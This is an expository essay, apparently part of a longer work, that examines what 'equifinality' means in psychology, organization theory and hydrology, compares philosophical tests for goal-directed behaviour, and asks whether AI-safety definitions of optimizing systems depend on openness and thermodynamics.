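Multifinality can occur even if, as in Bertalanffy's equations, the initial state and the parameters allow only one outcome, because researchers never describe a child's initial state completely. In Schlögl's reaction, starts of 1.9 and 2.1 lead to different final amounts, but someone who measured only to the nearest whole number would record both as 2. Children with the same early history may also live in different conditions later, which is equivalent to having different parameters. Chance can contribute too, as it did when a few of the switched-off bacteria switched on.

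How similar the outcomes are depends on the diagnosis. The standard American manual defines major depression by nine symptoms, of which a patient must have at least five, including low mood or loss of interest. These criteria allow 227 combinations of symptoms, and two patients may share only one symptom. Two such patients have reached the same end when described by diagnosis but not when described by symptoms, just as two fields can have the same average plant height but different species.

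Cicchetti and Rogosch trace the concept to embryology and repeat Bertalanffy's overstated claim about closed systems. However, they describe an open system in terms of organization and self-regulation, not the exchange of matter, and their advice to researchers does not depend on the idea of an open system.

### Different designs, equal performance

In organization theory, equifinality means that firms can perform equally well with different structures. This challenged contingency theory, which holds that the best structure depends on a firm's circumstances, such as how uncertain its market is. According to Furnari (2007), early contingency studies treated fit as a relationship between two variables, such as structure and uncertainty. That approach suggests a single best structure for each set of circumstances.

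Gresov and Drazin (1997), in *Equifinality: Functional equivalence in organization design*, argue that different structures can serve the same function. They distinguish situations by how much the demands on an organization conflict and how much choice of structure it has. Here the starting point becomes the demands on the firm, the route becomes its design, and the end state becomes its level of performance. The claim can be true even if no firm changes over time.

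When demands conflict and the options are few, every available design is a compromise. *Examining Configurations and Firm Performance in a Suboptimal Equifinality Context* investigates firms in this position. Suppose a hospital must be both cheap and quick. One design scores 8 out of 10 for cost and 4 for speed, and another scores 4 and 8. If both demands count equally, each design averages 6. If cost counts twice as much as speed, the first design scores 6.7 and the second 5.3. Whether the designs are equifinal therefore depends on who decides how much each demand counts. Gresov and Drazin suggest that people in this situation will claim that one function is more important than another, and that this increases the number of acceptable designs.

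Arrieta and Shrestha (2022) point out that a manager who simply looks for the best option cannot choose between several equally good ones, and that such ties become more common when uncertainty is high.

To find out whether different designs really do equally well, researchers can use Qualitative Comparative Analysis, which Kwiotkowska (2017) recommends for studying organizational configurations. It looks for combinations of features that go with an outcome, instead of estimating the effect of each feature separately. Imagine 40 firms, some of which give their teams autonomy and some of which rely on written rules:

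| Design | Firms | High performers |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy without rules | 10 | 9 |
| Rules without autonomy | 10 | 9 |
| Both | 10 | 3 |
| Neither | 10 | 2 |

Each feature works well without the other, but comparing firms on one feature at a time hides this. Of the 20 firms with autonomy, 12 perform well, compared with 11 of the 20 without it, and the figures for rules are the same. If the researcher requires a success rate of at least 80 per cent, two designs qualify, and together they account for 18 of the 23 high performers. If autonomy without rules worked equally well with and without profit sharing, the researcher would simplify the description of that design by leaving out profit sharing.

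The result depends on where the researcher draws the line between high and ordinary performance, just as GLUE depends on its limits of acceptability. If the firms with autonomy earn twice as much as those with rules, but both groups are above the line, the analysis treats them as equal. A survey at a single time also cannot establish that the design caused the success. Firms with many rules might do well because they sell to governments, which would put them in a different situation from the others.

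### Which meanings need an open system

The different meanings are easier to keep apart in a table:

| Meaning | Start | Route | End | Needs an open system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence of one system over time | Initial state | Changes in the system | Final state | Only in a strict version |
| Many causes of one outcome | Earlier events or conditions | Causal process | A disorder or a landform | No |
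| Many designs of equal worth | Demands on the organization | Its design | Level of performance | No |
| Many models of one data set | Equations and parameter values | Simulated processes | Acceptable fit | No |

Bertalanffy's theorem about closed systems uses the strict version in the first row, which lets the starts contain different amounts of material. Closed systems can easily fit the other meanings. A sealed bottle of water may freeze because someone put it in a freezer or left it outside on a winter night. Two sealed batteries with different chemistry may run a lamp for the same number of hours. In the A–B flask, rate constants of 3 and 1 predict a final mixture of 1 gram of A and 3 of B, and so do rate constants of 6 and 2. A chemist who measures only the final mixture can't tell which pair is right, but measurements during the reaction would distinguish them, because the second pair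 brings the flask to equilibrium twice as fast.

People, firms and rivers are all open systems, but this doesn't by itself explain why the word "equifinality" is applied to all three. The word has different meanings in different fields, and evidence for one meaning is not evidence for another. For example, a hydrologist who has found a hundred acceptable models of a river can't infer from their number whether the river will return to its usual flow after a flood.

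## Philosophers' tests for goal-directed behaviour

Bertalanffy offered equifinality as one scientific model of behaviour that seems to aim at a goal. The obvious objection is that it covers too much. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, and a pendulum swinging in air ends up hanging straight down, however far it was pulled aside. Both are equifinal, but hardly anyone would say that they have goals. Bertalanffy could accept this, since he listed true purposiveness as a separate type of finality. But distinguishing a hunting woodpecker from a marble still requires another condition.

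From the 1940s, engineers and philosophers looked for a condition for goal-directed behaviour that involved only ordinary causes, without minds or influences from the future. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, counts Bertalanffy's 1968 book among these attempts. He calls the task of excluding marbles and pendulums from the goal-directed systems the equilibrium problem.

Bedau considers two ways of avoiding the problem of the marble. The first, accepting that the marble has a goal, would give a goal to almost every process that restores an equilibrium, so the term would no longer distinguish anything. We also could not say that a faulty thermostat that kept a room at 30 °C was missing its goal, because 30 °C would be its goal. The second is to say that a system has a goal only if people care where it ends up. Bedau answers that undiscovered organisms have goals too, and that caring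 about a marble does not give it one.

The way scientists describe a system doesn't show whether it is goal-directed. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* repeats the point that physicists can state classical mechanics in the language of goals, using principles under which some quantity takes an extreme value.

### Correction by negative feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed negative feedback as the missing condition. According to Rubin and colleagues, Wiener came to the idea through work on aiming anti-aircraft guns and Rosenblueth through studying tremor. By feedback they mean that the margin of error between an object's present state and its goal controls what the object does. Their best example is a torpedo that seeks its target. A clock does not qualify, because it isn't moving towards any particular final condition.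 Neither does a gun, because someone can just as well fire it at random.

An earlier step in the paper's classification excludes the marble before this definition applies. Rosenblueth and colleagues look for purpose only in active behaviour, meaning behaviour for which the object itself supplies the energy, and a marble that rolls back after a nudge is using the energy of the nudge. The definition alone would seem to include the marble, since the force on it depends on how far it is from the bottom.

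Limiting purpose to active behaviour also excludes too much. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classes the soaring flight of a bird as passive, because the energy remains outside the bird. A vulture gliding towards a carcass would therefore count as purposeful only when it flapped its wings.

Goal-directed behaviour doesn't require feedback during the action either. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that signals from its eyes probably can't correct the movement. Rosenblueth and colleagues classify the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, although they also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback. The two statements are compatible if seeing the frog before the strike counts as feedback. Counting earlier signals doesn't help when the goal doesn't exist, a difficulty that the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised in 1959 and that *Operationalizing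 Goal Directedness* (Lee and McShea, 2020) summarizes. For example, people have searched for the philosopher's stone, which can't send signals because it doesn't exist.

The 1943 paper does not mention the exchange of matter. The closest it comes is requiring that the object supply its own energy, which a sealed torpedo can do with a battery. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* goes further, describing the problem as one of signals in closed paths, for which "considerations of energy were immaterial".

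### Many routes to one end

The British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite emphasised behaviour, whatever the mechanism behind it. His criterion in *Scientific Explanation* (1953) was plasticity. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) defines a system as plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by alternative causal paths. This is almost the same as Bertalanffy's loose description of equifinality, so the marble passes Braithwaite's test.

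Philosophers usually combine plasticity with persistence, the ability of a system to stay on course for an outcome by compensating for disturbances within a certain range. Tugby's example is a falcon, which heads for its prey from anywhere in a field and changes course if the prey moves. But the marble in the bowl is persistent too, because it rolls back after a nudge. It can even follow a moving target, since tilting the bowl shifts the lowest point and the marble rolls there.

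Tests of plasticity and persistence also exclude goal-directed behaviour that fails. Scheffler imagined a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat doesn't reach its goal by any route, and its posture would equally suit waiting for a bird. One reply is that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared. But this doesn't exclude the marble, which would also have rolled back if someone had nudged it. Tugby argues that the most obvious versions of this reply either face counterexamples or become empty, and explores the idea that goal-directedness is a real power of a system that we can't reduce to patterns of behaviour.

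Both properties concern outcomes, paths and disturbances. A sealed system can have all of these, so neither property depends on openness.

### Directive correlation

Gerd Sommerhoff had proposed a more demanding condition, called directive correlation, in *Analytical Biology* (1950). Some earlier circumstance must affect both the animal's behaviour and events in its surroundings, and the two must match so that the same outcome would have followed even if that circumstance had been different, within some range.

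Suppose a heron sees a fish turn left. The turn determines where the fish will be a moment later, and it also makes the heron strike to the left. If the fish had turned right, the heron would have struck to the right. It catches the fish either way, but it would miss if it struck left when the fish had turned right. Ashby, who built the homeostat, restated directive correlation in set theory in his journal in 1958, according to *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)* in the ashby.info index.

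Some old clock pendulums meet the condition without correcting anything. The weight hangs from a frame of steel and brass rods, which lowers it when the steel expands and raises it when the brass does. With 2.7 metres of steel and 1.7 metres of brass, a rise of 10 °C lengthens each metal by about 0.32 millimetres, and the pendulum stays 1 metre long. The temperature affects both metals, and their expansions would match at any ordinary temperature. The clockmaker wanted a constant length, but it is hard to say that the rods have that goal, because they would expand in the same way if the pendulum were already too long.

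Matter doesn't pass through these rods, so directive correlation doesn't require an open system. The heron is an open system, but Sommerhoff's condition concerns only how its strike matches the fish's movement.

### Nagel's independent variables

The marble's starting point determines both its distance from the bottom and the force pushing it back, so the two have to match, whereas the heron could have struck the wrong way. The American philosopher Ernest Nagel based a test on this difference in *The Structure of Science* (1961). The variables that govern a goal-directed system must be independent, meaning that at any given moment the value of one is compatible, within limits, with any value of the others.

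A 10-gram marble in a shallow bowl, curved like a sphere 20 centimetres in radius, fails the test. When the marble is 2 centimetres from the lowest point, gravity and the slope push it back with a force of about 0.01 newtons, and at 4 centimetres the force is about 0.02 newtons. The displacement determines the force, so the marble can't be 2 centimetres away and be subject to the larger force.

Body temperature passes. Suppose a 70-kilogram person at rest produces 100 watts of heat. In a warm room the body loses 100 watts, in a cold wind it loses 250, and shivering can produce an extra 150. Ignoring other responses, the body's temperature at first changes like this:

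| Heat loss | No shivering | Shivering |
|---|---|---|
| 100 watts | Steady | Rises by 2.2 °C an hour |
| 250 watts | Falls by 2.2 °C an hour | Steady |

All four combinations of heat loss and shivering are physically possible. An anaesthetized patient can lose heat without shivering, and someone with a rising fever may shiver in a warm bed. In a healthy person, the nervous system normally matches shivering to heat loss, producing the two combinations that keep body temperature steady. Nagel's test draws attention to this matching.

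The test does not require a system to be open. A sealed electric heater with a thermostat would pass it, because the room can lose heat quickly or slowly whether the heater is on or off.

### What has to be independent

It is hard to specify which variables must be independent in Nagel's test. In a healthy body, shivering depends on heat loss, so a strict reading would exclude the systems he wanted to include. Nagel (1977) returned to the subject in *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology*, after Andrew Woodfield had criticized his earlier account. His revised view, as Bedau reports it, was that the variables must be independent apart from the match that the system itself brings about. In a steam engine, for example, the governor's arms spread as the engine speeds up. With the governor disconnected, any spread of the arms is compatible with any engine speed, so the link comes from how the machine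 is built and not from the laws of nature alone.

Bedau finds a problem with each of several readings of the condition. Some of his examples involve the regulation of the blood's water content, which stays at about 90 per cent because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it.

| What must be independent | Problem |
|---|---|
| Any two variables that govern the system | Admits a pendulum on a rubber band, whose length changes with the temperature |
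| Two restoring forces | Admits a steel pendulum above a magnet |
| Two restoring forces that are also coordinated | Excludes blood water, since the kidneys and muscles respond to the blood and not to each other |
| The disturbance and the restoring force | Excludes most systems that do have goals |
| The same, apart from the match the system brings about | Admits the marble, because breaking the bowl also breaks the link |

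Nagel has a partial answer to the broken bowl. If the marble ends up on a flat table, only one sideways force is still possible at each position, which is zero. A disconnected governor is different, because its arms can have any spread at a given engine speed. But this answer assumes that the shape of the surface is fixed. If the bowl were soft rubber that could be pressed into different shapes, a marble 2 centimetres from the centre could experience many different forces, so displacement and force would be independent. Whether the marble passes therefore depends on whether we count the bowl's shape as a variable, which Nagel's condition doesn't specify.

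Requiring a more complicated link between disturbance and response doesn't exclude systems without goals either. Bedau describes a pendulum on a rubber band in a chamber whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. However long and indirect the causal connections, the pendulum would still have no goal.

### Whether the result benefits anything

Bedau argues that the marble isn't goal-directed because its behaviour isn't good for anything. He imagines a creature with an organ like a marble in a bowl that helps the creature keep its balance. This marble rolls exactly as the first one did, but it has a function and belongs to a goal-directed system because the creature benefits.

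This test bears most directly on open systems, and Bedau's examples suggest that openness is not enough for goal-directed behaviour. A plant and the whirlpool above a bath drain both exchange matter with their surroundings, and in both cases the pattern disappears if the supply of water stops. Water is good for the plant, which can be better or worse off, but not for the whirlpool, which has no interests.

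An example from Rosenblueth and Wiener, reported by Tugby, is a problem for this view. They pointed out in 1950 that a designer could unintentionally build a weapon organized to kill innocent people. It would pursue its victims as persistently as any other guided weapon, but might benefit nobody. Bedau could say that value is only part of what makes a system goal-directed, or that the weapon inherits its goal from a kind of device people build for their own benefit. The first reply doesn't explain why the weapon is goal-directed, and the second makes its goal depend on its history rather than its current behaviour. Bedau admits that his proposal needs clarification and qualification.

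### Fields and degrees

The biologist Daniel McShea asked what structure goal-directed systems share, rather than what condition all of them and no other systems meet. He proposed that each one moves inside a larger field that directs it. For a bacterium swimming towards food, the field is the gradient of the food's concentration, and for someone feeling along a wall for a light switch in the dark, it is the shape of the wall. The field makes persistence and plasticity possible because it can redirect the bacterium wherever a current carries it.

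Lee and McShea worked out how to measure both properties. Persistence is

P = (G/N − R)/(1 − R)

where N is the number of moves, G is the number that bring the system closer to the goal, and R is the share that would do so by chance. It is 0 for random movement and 1 if every move is in the right direction. To measure plasticity, they plot the length of the path to the goal against the starting distance and divide 1 by the slope of the line. A system that always goes straight to the goal scores 1.

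They applied these measures to *Escherichia coli* in a channel with a gradient of an attractive chemical, recording a move every half second. They also asked a person to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving one finger along the lines of a grid, and repeated this 40 times. These are typical results for the bacteria in the middle of the channel and for the person two to three grid units from the heat:

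| | Moves towards the goal | Expected by chance | Persistence | Plasticity over the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | 52% | 50% | 0.04 | 0.50 or 0.71 |
| Person | 66% | 44% | 0.39 | 0.18 |

The bacteria have two values for plasticity because Lee and McShea tried two finishing lines. Their higher plasticity doesn't mean that they navigate better than people. Lee and McShea counted only bacteria that reached the line while the camera was following them, which favours short paths. The person could feel the heat only from about four units away on average and had to search blindly before that. Even a perfect searcher would have scored below 1, because Lee and McShea measured the starting distance in a straight line but the path in steps along the grid. They warn against comparing the two species, and conclude only that goal-directedness varies by degree and has at least two partly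 independent components.

The measures can't solve the equilibrium problem. A marble rolling through thick honey towards the bottom of a bowl never overshoots, so along a single line it would score 1 on both measures, well above the bacteria and the person. Bertalanffy's one-substance vessel would do the same if we treated its amount as a position, since the amount always moves directly towards 20 grams. Lee and McShea say their numbers are meant only to compare systems that people already agree are goal-directed, not to identify such systems.

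The idea of a field doesn't exclude the marble either, because gravity and the bowl guide it from outside. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, argue that explaining goal-directed systems requires fields as well as mechanisms. This may be right about the bacterium, since we can't predict where it will go from its internal machinery unless we also know the gradient, but it is equally true of the marble.

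A field also doesn't have to supply matter that the system uses. Lee and McShea's experiment used a chemical that the bacteria can't metabolize, so it guided them without feeding them. The bacteria were still open systems, but their openness played no part in the measurement.

### Mistakes, beginnings and endings

Other recent work again looks for a feature that marbles lack. *Mistakes in action* focuses on survival goals and on two features, action and normativity (an action can be right or wrong for the occasion). Organisms start and stop these actions in response to markers, not to the goal itself. Blood platelets, for example, respond to a short sequence of amino acids that reliably indicates an injury. Because a marker can appear without the thing it indicates, the response can be a mistake. A marble can't roll back by mistake, because it responds to the displacement itself and not to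 a marker of it. If someone puts a lamp beside a thermostat, the thermostat can leave the rest of the room cold, which is something like a mistake, so the possibility of error doesn't by itself separate organisms from machines.

*Carving teleology at its joints (2024)* distinguishes kinds of goal-directedness by the temporal depth of the models that self-organizing systems embody, which is roughly how far those models extend in time. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama require at minimum that a system begin an action in relation to a goal, adjust it to compensate for disturbances, and end it appropriately, either by registering success and moving on or by giving up. The marble meets at most the second requirement. It starts to roll whenever the surface slopes, and friction stops it at the bottom whether or not anything has registered its arrival.

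Barandiaran and Rama also connect goals with how a system maintains its own organization. A living body needs food and the removal of waste for that maintenance, so the exchange of matter has an indirect role in their view. But the organization that has to maintain itself in their account is one of sensing and movement, and they don't mention a flow of matter in any of their three requirements.

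## Openness as a test for optimizing systems

The marble in the bowl is also a problem for AI safety researchers, who want to distinguish systems that steer events towards an outcome from those that merely settle. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move into a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, its basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. Flint's examples include a ball in a valley, a growing tree and a team of people building a house.

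Flint's definition of an optimizing system is close to equifinality, but it is stricter about the starting points and looser about the end. Flint requires the basin to be large compared with the target, while Bertalanffy never said how far the initial conditions may vary. Flint also accepts any member of the target set, instead of the fixed final value that Bertalanffy required. A tree that loses a branch still counts because it reaches full size, even though it grows into a different shape. The target can even be a repeating cycle. Flint's example is a satellite in orbit, but this must be a slip, because he explains elsewhere in the essay that a satellite stays in its new orbit after a push and so is not an optimizing system.

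A critical review posted with the essay calls the clause about disturbances redundant. A system that is still in its basin after a disturbance still heads for the target, just as recovery follows from equifinality if the parameters stay the same. But Flint's configurations cover everything in the system, including what Bertalanffy would have treated as parameters. For the one-substance vessel, they include the position of the inlet valve. The vessel recovers if someone adds material but not if someone turns the valve, so in Flint's terms it is robust along only the first of these dimensions.

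Flint's definition does not mention a flow of matter, and he even seals some of his examples. He puts the builders in a closed chamber with their food, materials and a power source, and the tree in a sealed block of space 100 metres on each side. The tree is an open system, since it takes in water and carbon dioxide, but the block around it is not. The tree grows the same way wherever we draw the boundary.

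His simplest example is a computer program that finds √2. It starts with a guess, x, and repeatedly replaces it using the rule

new x = x − 0.004x(x² − 2)

The program can still reach √2 if someone overwrites the guess while it is running. Flint writes that the first guess can be any number, but with his rule only some guesses work. Guesses between 0 and about 15.9 lead to √2, and the corresponding negative guesses lead to −√2. A guess of zero stays at zero, and guesses above about 22.4 or below about −22.4 produce ever larger numbers. The program is multistable, so overwriting 1.4 with −3 changes the answer from √2 to −√2.

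### The ball in the valley

Flint accepts that a ball in a valley is a weak optimizing system. It recovers from a change in its position or speed, but a barrier can stop it. If we add a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom, the combined system can also overcome the barrier, so it is a stronger optimizing system. Flint sees a continuous range between the two.

Bedau objected to a similar treatment of the marble because it would attribute a goal to almost every process that restores an equilibrium. Flint avoids part of this objection by not attributing goals to all optimizing systems. For example, he considers the tree an optimizing system but not a goal-directed agent.

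He also suggests measuring how easily a system can acquire a new target. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot push the ball to the top of the valley, whereas no change that small would make the ball alone roll somewhere else. This "retargetability" separates the robot from the ball better than robustness does, but it does not require a controller, since a slight turn of the inlet valve gives the one-substance vessel a new final amount.

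Several commenters thought the definition was too broad. A metal bar evens out its temperature from almost any starting distribution, so one suggested that every closed system might count as optimizing for entropy. Another pointed out that we can enlarge the basin at will by adding irrelevant variables that the system always resets to zero. A different commenter thought the definition was too narrow, because a program that finds the best answer in one algebraic step has no intermediate guess to disturb.

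The critical review argues that the definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without requiring this ability, according to the review, the definition would put pandemics and runaway global warming in the same class of risk as artificial intelligence.

### Counting optimization in bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, had proposed a measure based on how improbable an outcome is. It requires a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best. If all outcomes are equally likely, the measure is

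bits = log₂(all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

If only one in a million possible outcomes would be at least as good as the actual one, the system has achieved about 20 bits of optimization. Suppose the temperature in a box could be anywhere from 0 to 32 °C, and a thermostat keeps it within half a degree of a preferred 20 °C. The target covers one degree out of 32, so the thermostat achieves 5 bits.

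Coffee left in a room at 20 °C ends up in the same range, and its score depends on the baseline. Yudkowsky measures how improbable the outcome would be without any optimization. Coffee is almost certain to reach room temperature without an optimizer, so it scores close to zero. But this baseline requires us to know which processes are optimizers before we can calculate the score. Yudkowsky calls something an optimizer only if doing so improves our predictions and no better description makes it unnecessary. For example, if we can say that a coin always lands heads, we don't need to suppose that it wants to.

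In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan (2018) criticizes definitions that say a system optimizes any quantity that would be much lower without it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is only a rigid object that someone designed for that purpose. Filan's liver keeps him alive to earn money, but it isn't optimizing his bank balance. He grants that Yudkowsky's definition excludes the cap because a simpler description of it is available. He is uneasy about this answer, though, because a system could be easy to predict from its code and still be an optimizer. He wants a definition based on internal workings, so that a programmer could check whether an algorithm is optimizing before running it.

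Flint excludes the cap for a different reason. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target is no smaller than the basin, and water that escapes doesn't return. One commenter replied that the basin could be larger, with water vapour anywhere in a sealed room and a cap that lets molecules in but not out. All the water would eventually collect in the bottle. This system would satisfy Flint's definition, but no passive cap can work like that.

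### Why convergence needs an outlet

The reason is a theorem about the exact dynamics of isolated systems. Specifying the exact state of a gas of N atoms takes 6N numbers, three for each atom's position and three for its momentum. *Entropy and Temperature* describes each state as a point in a space with 6N dimensions, so a set of possible states has a volume. Yudkowsky explains in *The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition* that the second law follows from a theorem that this volume stays the same as an isolated system evolves. The shape of the set can change a great deal.

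If every state in a basin ends in the target set, the target must have at least as much volume as the basin. An isolated system therefore cannot meet Flint's definition if we count exact states. The argument resembles Bertalanffy's theorem about closed systems, but the conserved quantity is volume instead of mass. It also goes further, because it applies even to starting states with the same mass and energy.

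Part of an isolated system can still converge. If many marbles are each released in their own bowl with slightly different positions and velocities, they cover an area on a graph of velocity against position. Without friction this area never changes, but friction might halve it every second, leaving about a thousandth after ten seconds. Each marble would come to rest even inside a perfectly insulated box. The differences between their starting positions and velocities would remain in the motions of molecules in the bowl and the air, where nobody could find them.

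If a switch is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, forcing it to 1 makes two possible states converge to one, so something else must gain at least k ln 2 of entropy, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, this means giving off at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. Yudkowsky uses such a switch to argue that optimization moves entropy out of the things we care about and into waste heat.

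The imaginary bottle cap would have to meet this requirement many times over. If the room is about 33,000 times as large as the bottle, trapping one molecule of vapour reduces the uncertainty about its position by 15 bits. The entropy of something else must then rise by at least 15 k ln 2, and a cap with no source of energy cannot cause this. The cap's own thermal motion would let molecules out as well as in. A refrigerated bottle can collect water from the air, but its refrigerator has to release heat.

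*Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (Daniel C, 2025) lists three ways for an agent to reduce the entropy of part of the world. It can release heat into the surroundings. It can measure that part and store the result, which moves the entropy into its own memory. Or it can use information it already has. Suppose a record in the agent's memory always matches a switch that can be 0 or 1, so the only combinations of switch and record are 0–0 and 1–1. Setting the switch to 1 turns these into 1–0 and 1–1, which are still two different states, so the agent need not release any heat. If the record were unrelated to the switch, there would be four combinations at the start and only two after the switch was set to 1, so the agent would need another outlet for the entropy.

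The k ln 2 minimum therefore applies when no such record exists. In every case, the part that converges must interact with something else, which in ordinary systems means giving off heat.

### Gas in a box

A gas released from one half of a box spreads through all of it, wherever its molecules start within that half. If we record only how many molecules are in each half, very different starting arrangements seem to converge. With 100 molecules, only one arrangement in 2¹⁰⁰ has them all on the left, while about 96 per cent have between 40 and 60 there. With 10,000 molecules, over 99.99 per cent of arrangements have between 4,800 and 5,200 on the left. The gas has therefore moved from a small set of arrangements into a set that includes almost all of them.

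Flint excludes the universe as a whole on similar grounds, or at most counts it as an extremely weak optimizing system, because nearly all of its possible configurations are close to maximum entropy. The same reasoning answers the objection about the metal bar, because nearly all the exact states with a given total energy have an almost even temperature.

The sealed block with the tree is harder to defend. Clwainwright, another commenter on Flint's essay, objected that no closed physical system meets the definition, because entropy increases and the target is never smaller than the basin. The comment gives the example of a mushroom growing in a sealed container of soil and air. If we count every atom, the grown mushroom and its waste products can be arranged in more ways than the original spores and soil. The target looks small only if we count arrangements of the mushroom and ignore the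 rest. Yudkowsky's preference ordering lets us do this openly, but then whether the system is optimizing depends partly on what we choose to count.

In reply to the objection, Thomas Kwa proposed that the surroundings should supply low-entropy power and take away entropy. He suggested that a system with X bits of optimization power must get rid of at least X bits of entropy, though he noted that he didn't know statistical mechanics. The converse is false, because the covered cup of coffee lost about 2 × 10²⁵ bits of entropy as it cooled to room temperature but optimized at most its own temperature.

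### What a continuing supply adds

A system that settles once, like coffee cooling in a room, needs only an outlet for entropy. A system that keeps itself away from equilibrium also needs a supply of usable energy. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* distinguishes between heat from a system's surroundings and energy that can do work, which living things usually need. One of its examples is the Earth, which receives sunlight and radiates energy back into space. The Earth is nearly a closed system because it exchanges very little matter with its surroundings, yet it contains all the organisms Bertalanffy wanted to explain.

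A supply can also come from inside the boundary. For example, a sealed box containing a thermostat, a heater and a battery might lose half a watt for each degree it is warmer than its surroundings. Keeping it at 20 °C in a place at 10 °C takes 5 watts, so a 50-watt-hour battery lasts ten hours. The box then cools to 10 °C. Flint allows for such cases by suggesting that a definition could either assume an outside power source or apply only up to a certain time. Food or fuel from outside lets a system continue for longer, but so does an electric cable, without bringing in any matter.

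### Changing the consequences

*Defining optimization*, by Dovetail, a group that works on the theory of agents, notes that optimizing systems have no accepted formal definition. It distinguishes agents, which try to bring about changes, from a ball rolling into a valley. Another of Dovetail's proposals, *Order-theoretic optimization*, uses an ordering of states and an ordering of times, and does not require anyone to prefer the higher states. The difficulty is restricting the choice of ordering, since any process that never repeats a state moves upwards in some ordering.

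One way to find out whether a system is pursuing a goal is to change the consequences of its behaviour and see whether the behaviour changes too. If a device at the bottom of a bowl crushes every marble that arrives, the next marble will still roll down. A rat that gets an electric shock whenever it visits a food dish will usually learn to avoid the dish.

The experimenter must change only the consequences of the behaviour. Tilting the bowl doesn't meet this condition, because it sends the marble to a different place by changing the force on it. The system also needs a chance to learn of the change, or even the rat would fail the test on its first visit.

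An ordinary thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces its heater with a cooler, it turns the cooler on when the box gets too cold, and the box gets even colder. An engineer who knew about the cooler would have wired the thermostat differently, so the thermostat might pass if we counted the engineer as part of the system. Ashby's homeostat comes closer to passing by itself, because it could change its own configuration. In principle, it could do this on battery power in a sealed box.

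### Six systems compared

This table applies the tests to six systems. It uses the ordinary form of Nagel's condition, in which the disturbance must not by itself determine the response.

| System | Open to matter? | Same end from different starts? | Flint's definition | Nagel's condition | Behaviour changes with its consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damped ball in a bowl | No | Yes | Weakly | No | No |
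| Coffee under a lid | No | Yes, in temperature | Weakly, leaving out the room | No | No |
| Stirred reactor fed at 50 °C | Yes | No, about 54 °C or 146 °C | Weakly, with two targets | No | No |
| Candle flame | Yes | Yes, once lit | Weakly | No | No |
| Battery-powered thermostat in a sealed box | No | Yes, until the battery runs out | Yes | Yes | No |
| Growing rat | Yes | Not after early hunger | Yes | Yes | Yes, when it looks for food |

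All six systems give off heat, so energy exchange does not distinguish the rat from the ball. Matter exchange does, but it also groups the flame and the reactor with the rat. If we used openness to predict which systems meet Nagel's condition, we would be wrong about the reactor, the flame and the thermostat. The list deliberately includes awkward cases, so three mistakes in six is not an estimate of how often such predictions would be wrong in general.

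The reactor also separates Flint's definition from equifinality, because Flint allows a target set with more than one member.

The rat gives different results depending on which activity we test, though it exchanges matter with its surroundings in both. Its search for food changes when the consequences change, but its growth probably does not, at least within one lifetime. If being large became dangerous, a well-fed young rat would presumably keep growing. The growth equation also describes the rat's catch-up growth without any comparison with a target size.
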